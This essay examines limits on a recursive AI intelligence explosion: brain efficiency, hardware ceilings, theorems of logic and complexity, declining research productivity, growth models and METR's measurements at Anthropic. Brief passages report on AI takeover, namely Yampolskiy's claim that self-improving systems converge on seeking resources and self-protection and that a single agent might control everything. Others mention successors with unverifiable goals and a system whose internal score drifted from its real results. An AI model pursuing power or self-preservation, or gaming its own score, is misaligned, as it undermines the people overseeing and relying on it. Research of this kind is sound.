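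Cannell accepts that a reversible computer could in theory beat the brain by a wide margin, but argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is near a frontier where any gain in energy efficiency makes something else worse, such as size, speed or reliability. If so, Cannell argues, engineers will have used up most of the available hardware improvements by the time they match the brain, leaving little to drive a sudden intelligence explosion.

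Some biology supports this. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculated that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are too noisy to work if they are thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single ion channel that opens by accident can set off a false signal. Some axons in the cortex are already close to that size. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Wolpert also thinks the brain's huge energy needs are a reason to presume that evolution has made it very efficient.

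These limits apply to neurons, but engineers can use other components. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, started a long argument over this. Critics pointed out that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit from one place to another, so the energy brains use for signalling reflects their materials. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

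Another reply is that a system made of efficient parts can still do unnecessary work. Engineers can often remove much of an artificial network without changing its output, and the same might be true of a brain. Even if every synapse were perfectly efficient, a better algorithm could need fewer of them.

Cannell makes a good case that it would be hard to build a machine that is a million times more energy-efficient than the brain and matches it in every other respect. But energy efficiency matters less than it seems to for self-upgrading systems, which do not have to run on 10 or 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, it performs about seven times as many operations per joule as a Vera Rubin system does at 8-bit precision. The estimated CMOS ceiling is well above both.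 The disagreement over software is more important, since Cannell also doubts that much better algorithms exist.

### Ceilings below the limits of physics

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stall well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. It could run out of training data on subjects that people seldom put into words. It could also reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips while other designs still had plenty of room to improve. The 200-fold ceiling on CMOS is a limit of this kind. A self-upgrading system might get past it by switching to a different technology, but only if it could find and build one.

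There are further limits on how much intelligence any design can get from a given amount of resources. Even a system with perfect algorithms and hardware would be limited by its resources, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Reaching the others would take a very long time, because the volume within reach grows only with the cube of travel time. Ord's last ceiling is on what intelligence itself can achieve. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, and would still lose a game if its opponent started with a big enough advantage.

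Growing size or complexity could also strain a system until it stopped improving, as Good feared for very large brains. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

Ord thinks limits on speed are likely too, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. If each round makes a system 10% more capable and takes at least a week, the growth rate stops rising once capability grows about 140-fold a year. Ord expects this steady growth to slow as the system approaches a ceiling.

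### More computation without better answers

Most of the room for growth that Forethought measures is in effective compute, which helps with a task only to the extent that more thinking improves the result. In Cannell's example, the rules of Go are so simple that a small network can learn to predict the game almost perfectly, and a network the size of the cortex would waste nearly all of its capacity.

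Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements ten times as accurate delay a given error by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or less than a week, and measurements a million times as accurate delay it by only about 40 days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same few days however intelligent the forecaster is, and extra computation does not provide the measurements.

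Predicting other agents can be just as hard, because they react to what they expect the forecaster to do. Two equally capable AIs that trade against each other might both become a thousand times better at forecasting without either earning more.

Ord adds that some tasks have no clear test of success. Recent AI models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check their answers during training. Where nobody can check answers reliably, progress might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

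An intelligent system can sometimes avoid needing to predict an event. A farmer with a strong greenhouse does not have to know when it will hail, and an engineer can design a bridge to withstand the worst storm in a thousand years without knowing when that storm will come. Limits on prediction therefore do not always limit what a system can achieve, but building the greenhouse or the bridge takes materials and time as well as thought.

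## Do theorems about logic and computation set a limit?

Beyond the physical limits on how much computing a machine can do, mathematics limits what any amount of computing can achieve. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy collected more than a dozen theorems and arguments that might stop a system from improving itself. A theorem sets a hard limit on self-upgrading only if it rules out something the system needs. Most of these theorems rule out methods that are perfect or work in every case, and people manage without such methods all the time.

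### Testing any possible program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. Yampolskiy uses the theorem to argue that no test can determine whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent, yet a self-upgrading system has to evaluate its redesigned code.

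A system that designs its own successor can stick to designs it knows how to check, as programmers do, so it does not need a test that works on every program. For example, a loop that counts down from ten will clearly stop. Yampolskiy accepts that programs written for a particular purpose avoid the theorem, but adds that it is still hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. One version may be better at chess and another at poker, and nobody has a good test for intelligence far above the human level. This is a practical limit, and some cases are easy, since even a weak chess player can find out which of two engines is stronger by having them play each other.

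*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a related result about systems that revise themselves. Lu groups yes-or-no problems by whether a program with given outside resources could ever solve them. A system can rewrite its problem-solver, its evaluator and even the part that does the rewriting, but without new outside resources it can never solve a problem outside its group. Chen and colleagues interpreted an earlier version of this work as showing that internal revision alone cannot produce the jump in capability that stories of self-improvement assume.

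That reading is too strong because Lu's groups don't account for time or memory. A 1980s home computer would be in the same group as a modern data centre. Lu states that the result sets no limit on how fast a system can improve.

Lu also studies when a system that learns a rule from a teacher can be certain it has learned the rule. Suppose a hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of any whole number and gives yes if the total is odd and no if it is even. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told no, yes and yes. Two rules still fit: "the last two digits add up to an odd number" and "the third digit from the end is 1". Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have determined the answer for every number. Lu proves that no program can find a decisive set of questions for every possible family of rules.

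Engineers can often accept a small risk of error instead. In Lu's experiments, when informative examples were rare, a learner that tolerated an error rate of up to 2% could stop consulting its teacher in about 91% of trials. Its error rate then averaged only 0.3%. A learner that waited until random examples had proved its rule correct could stop in only about 5% of trials.

### Proving a successor trustworthy

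Löb's theorem limits what a system of logic can prove about its own reliability. It applies to any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A consistent system cannot prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. It therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always right.

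Suppose a self-upgrading system acts only after proving that the action is good. Before building a faster successor that reasons by the same rules, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good. Löb's theorem rules out such a general proof about its own rules. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The system could approve a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the last.

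Few self-upgrading systems would need such a proof. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts Gödel machines, which rewrite themselves only after proving that the change helps, with systems that build a replacement and test it. AI developers work by testing, so Löb's theorem does not stop them.

The theorem matters more for safety than for capability. A system might hesitate to build a successor whose goals it could not verify, and its human overseers would have the same reason for caution. Tests can miss rare flaws, and Yampolskiy worries that these could accumulate over generations as harmful mutations do. If each new version has a 1% chance of introducing an undetected flaw, the chance of at least one after 100 versions is about 63%.

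Using probabilities may partly get round the obstacle. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later judgements. Their method is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can have good reason to trust its future self without a proof.

### Getting out more than went in

The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program working alone cannot produce anything much more complex than itself, because the program already describes its output. Yampolskiy cites a calculation by Matt Mahoney that applies this limit to self-improvement. Anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can run the process to produce the *n*th successor. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits of complexity.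 Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

However, algorithmic complexity measures length, not usefulness. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would not finish choosing its first move within the lifetime of the universe. A modern engine is much longer and plays imperfectly, but it chooses moves fast enough to win games. A self-upgrading system could likewise improve enormously by finding faster ways to compute answers that its code already determines. The calculation also applies only to a system that receives nothing from outside, and even a thermometer reading gives a system information that was not in its code.

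Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. The rewriting would count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn the piano, since anyone able to learn it would already be able to play. Yampolskiy confuses what a system can do now with what it could do eventually, and the purpose of self-upgrading is to turn eventual abilities into current ones.

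### Would all such systems end up alike?

Yampolskiy proposes a "convergence theory", in which self-upgrading systems end up with the same design wherever they start. If intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes, then shorten their code to run faster until each becomes the smallest program with that level of intelligence. This program would resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and that no real computer could run exactly.

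In this theory, goals converge too, because almost any system benefits from gathering resources and protecting itself. Yampolskiy thinks a single agent could end up in control of everything. More speculatively, systems in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without communicating, since each could predict the other by simulating it.

Yampolskiy allows that the designs need not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach that limit, or if systems specialise in different environments. The theory's step from speed to short code is a deeper problem. The shortest program can be hopelessly slow, as with chess, so systems optimising for speed would often keep longer ones. They also could not always determine whether they had found the shortest, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in every case. And systems can pursue the same resources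 without sharing the same goals, as when two countries go to war over an oilfield.

### Learning from one's own output

A theorem about self-training is closer to how engineers build AI. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model trained only to predict text that its predecessor wrote. If the old model continues a sentence with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, the best possible successor does the same. Perfect training would therefore only copy the old model, so this method cannot lead to unlimited improvement.

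Imperfect imitation can make the model worse. Each generation trains on a limited sample, so a rare word may drop out by chance and never return. In a simple version where each generation copies the word frequencies in a sample of *N* words, diversity (the chance that two randomly chosen words differ) shrinks by a fraction 1/*N* each round, on average. With samples of 100 words, an average of half the diversity is lost in about 69 rounds.

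Outside information can prevent this, even in shrinking amounts. Suppose each round of training mixes in a share of real data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 99 rounds reduce the model's initial error to a hundredth of its original size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Chen and colleagues report that on this theory a system needs either an outside signal that never fades or the ability to build and test explicit models, such as programs and equations. The requirement in the current version of the paper is less strict, as the share of outside data can shrink towards zero provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit.

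The outside signal also doesn't have to come from people. A Go program can generate all its own training games, but the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, a stopwatch can show that new code is slower, and an experiment can refute a theory. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as outside signals. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to systems that run code, use measuring instruments or check proofs, which include most serious attempts at self-improvement today.

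*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models revising their own text without a good signal usually stop improving within a few rounds, which fits the theory. Yampolskiy describes a similar pattern in a compiler, a program that translates other programs and can make them faster. Applied to its own code, a compiler might speed itself up by 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon not at all, because the same methods have nothing left to improve.

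Chen and colleagues describe a more successful case, A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system ran several weeks of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. The result placed eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. During the run, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results were not improving, and it changed its search to stop relying on that score. It could detect the problem only because it had an external result to compare with.

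Zenil and colleagues think the difficult case is when the test itself has to improve. A Go program never needs a better definition of winning, but a system investigating unfamiliar physics has to decide what to measure and which instruments to build. No theorem rules out a machine doing this, but it does need contact with the world, which may be slow.

### Problems that take too long

A computer could solve some problems only after an impractically long time. In the travelling-salesman problem, a driver wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different routes, and the number grows very quickly as cities are added. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Many design problems are also NP-hard,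 including the general problem of finding the best settings for a neural network.

The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against a rapid intelligence explosion, as the essayist Gwern recounts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Suppose it takes four times as much work to design a mind that is twice as intelligent. A team with an intelligence of 1 does 4 units of work and builds a mind with an intelligence of 2. That mind works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in the same time and builds one with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. The mind after that reaches about 3.36, and the series never passes 4.

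This ceiling depends on each mind designing its successor from scratch. If each mind only has to do the extra work of improving on its own design, the series runs 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and keeps rising. In the long run, it rises by nearly 1.5 a round. Even if every mind starts from scratch, doubling the available computing power raises the ceiling from 4 to 8. Gwern points out that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources, which a capable system could probably increase.

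Gwern's main reply is that NP-hardness concerns methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Naam's example was predicting how proteins fold, which is intractable as an exact physics calculation, but the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures accurately by learning from known ones. Another option is to change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow.

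A slightly better solution can also be worth a lot. An agent that wins 51% of even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. Chess and Go are very hard in the formal sense when the board can be any size, yet computers easily beat the best human players.

Gwern's argument shows that NP-hardness does not keep machines near the human level, but it doesn't show that better minds are easy to design. A designer needs only a better mind, not the best possible one, and no theorem establishes how hard such an improvement usually is.

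Beliefs about which problems are hard can also turn out to be wrong. In *What AI math is like*, the programmer Vitalik (2026) lists the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis among recent AI discoveries. This was a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve the worst cases of a standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof does not make the puzzle easy, because a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be impractically long for large cases. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed another belief about hardness by proving that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

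### A proved floor

AI models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. If each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the answer, or *n*³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 by sharing work between entries. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October 2026 OpenAI used AI-generated mathematics to reach 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method has a lower exponent.

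For matrices with a million rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the exponents give:

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Record in 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Only writing out the answer | 2 | 10¹² |

The new method takes about 30,000 times fewer steps than the schoolbook method and about 5 times fewer than the earlier record. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would allow another 30-fold saving. The proof rules that out by contradiction. A method with a lower exponent than the new one could be used to shrink certain networks that check whether all items in a list are different below the minimum size OpenAI proved for them. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked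 proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes a little too far in arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mainly describe what happens as problems grow without end. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum that holds for every problem size *n*. Any general method, including any found by a future intelligence, needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or about 1.6 × 10¹³ when *n* is a million.

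The same result is an example of AI getting past a practical limit. Human researchers had been stuck near 2.37 for decades, and AI reached the best possible exponent within months. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was even more surprised that AI could prove any minimum above 2, which he had expected to be almost as hard as proving that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Experts had also misjudged a related limit, this time by setting it too high. Many believed that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers must take about *n* log *n* steps, until OpenAI's AI found a method that takes slightly fewer.

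These discoveries will probably do little for today's computers. Vitalik describes most of the new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for practical use. If the new matrix method had an overhead of a billion, for example, it would beat the schoolbook method only for matrices more than a trillion entries wide, and the world's computers could not store one. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version, a first step towards finding out how large the overhead is.

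Matrices in large AI models are often around 10,000 entries wide. At that size, faster multiplication could increase effective compute by a factor of about 1,000 at most, and only if the method had the best exponent and no overhead. But the floor applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. If all the entries off the diagonal are zero, for example, *n* multiplications are enough. A self-upgrading system could design models that use such special matrices, accept approximate answers or multiply fewer matrices.

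The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a minimum operation count much closer to what existing methods need. The standard algorithm, published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI's first improvement, in October 2026, was faster only in what *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called "some VERY theoretical sense". *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI then found the best possible growth rate, about *N* times the square root of log *N*. That result applies to methods that build the answer from weighted sums of the samples.

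For a million samples, log₂ *N* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible method of this kind is about 4.5 times as fast as the one from 1965. An engineer who needs a larger gain has to change the problem. In 2012 Haitham Hassanieh and colleagues at MIT did this for signals in which only a few frequencies matter, as in much audio and video. Their method estimates those frequencies without reading every sample.

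## Does research get harder faster than the researchers improve?

Researchers can run short of easy improvements long before they reach a proved minimum like the one for matrix multiplication. Each improvement lets a self-upgrading system do more research, but the next improvement may also take more research to find. Progress speeds up if the amount of research the system can do grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. Published estimates for AI software differ on which grows faster. In 2026 one company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but this could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration.

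### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that accelerating growth would last. The best documented is that good ideas become scarce. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish live in the shallows and bite easily, but later ones are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer.

Research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, has fallen in many fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

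The standard source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up that pace only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity across the whole economy may halve about every 13 years. If so, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep technology improving at the same rate.

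Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline in research productivity, because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever works on them. One exception is the growing amount people must learn before they can contribute to a field, since machines handle large stocks of knowledge better. Even a small decline adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. If research productivity falls by 5% each round, less than 8% of it remains after 50 rounds.

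This evidence undermines an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each unit of improvement takes. He supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. But effort on chips rose 18-fold, as Thorstad points out, so improvement was getting harder.

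Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, even though the difference in their abilities was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

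### Why harder research can still speed up

Thorstad's chip example shows how a growing supply of researchers can outpace the growing difficulty of research. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the number of transistors.

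If researchers ran on the chips they improve, as Yudkowsky imagined, each doubling of chip power would also double the research effort. By these figures, research effort would double five times for every doubling that the rising difficulty required, so progress would accelerate even though chip research was becoming much harder. Thorstad does not make this calculation, which leaves out the factories and equipment that chip research needs and assumes that a chip with twice as many transistors can do twice as much research. Still, falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

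The economy as a whole looks much less promising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a round figure of 4% a year for the growth of research effort. If technology improves by 1% a year in return, research effort has to double four times for technology to double once. If each doubling of technology only doubled the number of researchers, research would get harder faster than their number grew.

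Even these low returns would allow a large one-off gain. A thousandfold increase in the total amount of research ever done would make technology about 5.6 times as good (the fourth root of 1,000). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that an enormous influx of cognitive labour could often still bring dramatic progress in fields that depend on physical experiments.

Everyone in this dispute can therefore accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about how quickly this happens in AI research, where the returns might be like those for chips, those for the whole economy, or somewhere in between.

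### The growth equation

Ord sets out the standard way to model this, starting from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

For AI research, *A* is how efficiently AI systems turn computing power into research. The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

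The exponent λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, then once *A* has quadrupled, the same number of researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did at the start.

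Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*. The amount of research labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

The constants *δ* and *C*^λ combine into a single constant *k*, so the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^r, with *r* = 1 + λ − β.

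Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Many economists use the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times *A* doubles when the total amount of research doubles, and it is above 1 exactly when *r* is. The chip figures imply a ratio of about 5, and the whole-economy example implies a ratio of one quarter.

Small differences in *r* lead to very different outcomes. If *A* and *k* both start at 1, the equation gives:

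| Time | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 15 | 49 | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | no finite value |

With *r* at 0.75, *A* equals (1 + *t*/4)⁴, and its percentage growth rate halves by time 4. With *r* at 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage rate stays constant. With *r* at 1.25, *A* equals 1/(1 − *t*/4)⁴. Its percentage growth rate doubles by time 2, again by time 3 and again by time 3.5. At time 4 the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined.

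No real process could follow that last curve to the end. If the unit of time is a year, *A* would take about 13 days to rise from 10⁸ to 10¹² and only about 32 more hours to reach 10¹⁶. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, which would stop growth from speeding up, and there is also a limit to how much the software can improve. If it can improve by nine more orders of magnitude, the curve would reach that limit about eight days before the date at which it becomes infinite.

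Ord points out that this model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. When *A* reaches 100, the same computers can run 100 times as many AI researchers, but each is no cleverer than before. In practice, AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates for AI software

To apply the equation, economists need to know the returns to research on AI software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that these are hard to estimate well for frontier AI. Estimating them requires data on both the rate of improvement and the growth in research that produced it, and AI companies publish little about either.

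In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to estimate the returns and also changes the standard model, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The new model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems do with each unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do at all.

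People have to do the research tasks that AI systems cannot, which limits the benefit of making software more efficient. Using Tadepalli's value for how well one kind of research work can replace another, unlimited AI labour would increase total research about sixfold if it could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. A lasting acceleration requires AI systems to keep becoming more capable, which raises this limit, and to stay efficient enough to supply the labour needed to approach it.

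The capability estimate relies on time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. To convert this into the share of research tasks that AI can do, Tadepalli assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. For example, if the share of tasks longer than a given length halved each time that length quadrupled, quadrupling the time horizon would halve the share of tasks that AI could not do.

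| Type of improvement | Estimated returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people. In simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty, this happened 49% of the time. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

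Ord's equation shows how much the uncertainty about efficiency matters. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.5, and *A* and *k* start at 1. With returns of 0.45, *A* reaches about 8 at time 4. With returns of 1.07, it reaches about 73, not far above the 55 of ordinary exponential growth. With returns of 2.52, it becomes infinite at about time 3.3. The published interval therefore includes both growth slower than exponential and growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

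In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, the self-improvement loop sustains itself if each extra point raises AI researchers' productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, is about 9%. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase the loop needs.

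Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger. Tadepalli's even odds are consistent with this, because they concern where the process is heading in the long run, not how strong the loop is today. Both papers say that better data could change the answer.

### Why past returns cannot settle the question

Measurement error is part of the difficulty. At time 1 in the table of growth curves, the three values of *A* are 2.4, 2.7 and 3.2. Someone measuring *A* only to within 20% could not tell the curves apart, even though one of them becomes infinite three time units later.

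Ord's more fundamental point is that even perfect measurements over a finite period would not be enough, because returns can change afterwards. Suppose *r* is 1.25 until time 3, when *A* is 256, and then drops to 0.75 because the easy ideas have run out. *A* keeps growing, at first at the same speed, but its proportional growth rate falls, and it reaches about 4,100 at time 4. A researcher who had measured the process perfectly up to time 3 would have predicted that *A* would become infinite. A process with low returns at first could also take off later, perhaps when AI systems became able to do a part of research that had been holding back the rest.

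Calculating when *A* would become infinite requires adding up the time taken by every step of its growth, including future steps. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. Knowing whether the returns are rising or falling also helps.

The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its progress looks linear on that scale. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 78% a year, which is exponential growth.

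This weakens another of Thorstad's arguments, which relies on a finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In chess and Go, the gains are linear because they are measured in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale. But nobody has shown which scale tracks the ability to design better AI, and Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who prefers another scale should explain why it does.

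The choice of scale matters less for growth that reaches infinity on a finite date. If a quantity becomes infinite on a given date, so does its logarithm. Ord warns of an exception for measures such as the average time between mistakes. As a system approaches 100% reliability on some type of task, this time goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfect at that type of task. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on it, so fast growth in time horizons may overstate progress towards doing all of AI research.

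### How fast the software is improving

In December 2025, Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI published the estimate that software efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower measure, the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They note that a fuller measure would also include what models can do with their training and how the gains depend on a model's size.

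The difference could determine whether returns are above or below 1. If research effort grew fourfold a year (two doublings), a sixfold gain in efficiency (about 2.6 doublings) would mean returns of about 1.3, while a 2.5-fold gain (about 1.3 doublings) would mean returns of about 0.7. Tadepalli found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by as much as a factor of ten, and that this uncertainty mattered more than all the others combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

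Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. This makes the loop more plausible, since AI researchers can work on algorithms without waiting for anyone to build more chips. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms' share of the growth also doesn't show how much extra research it took to improve them.

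### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use.

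METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

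METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence may well make a stronger case than the published scores, but METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

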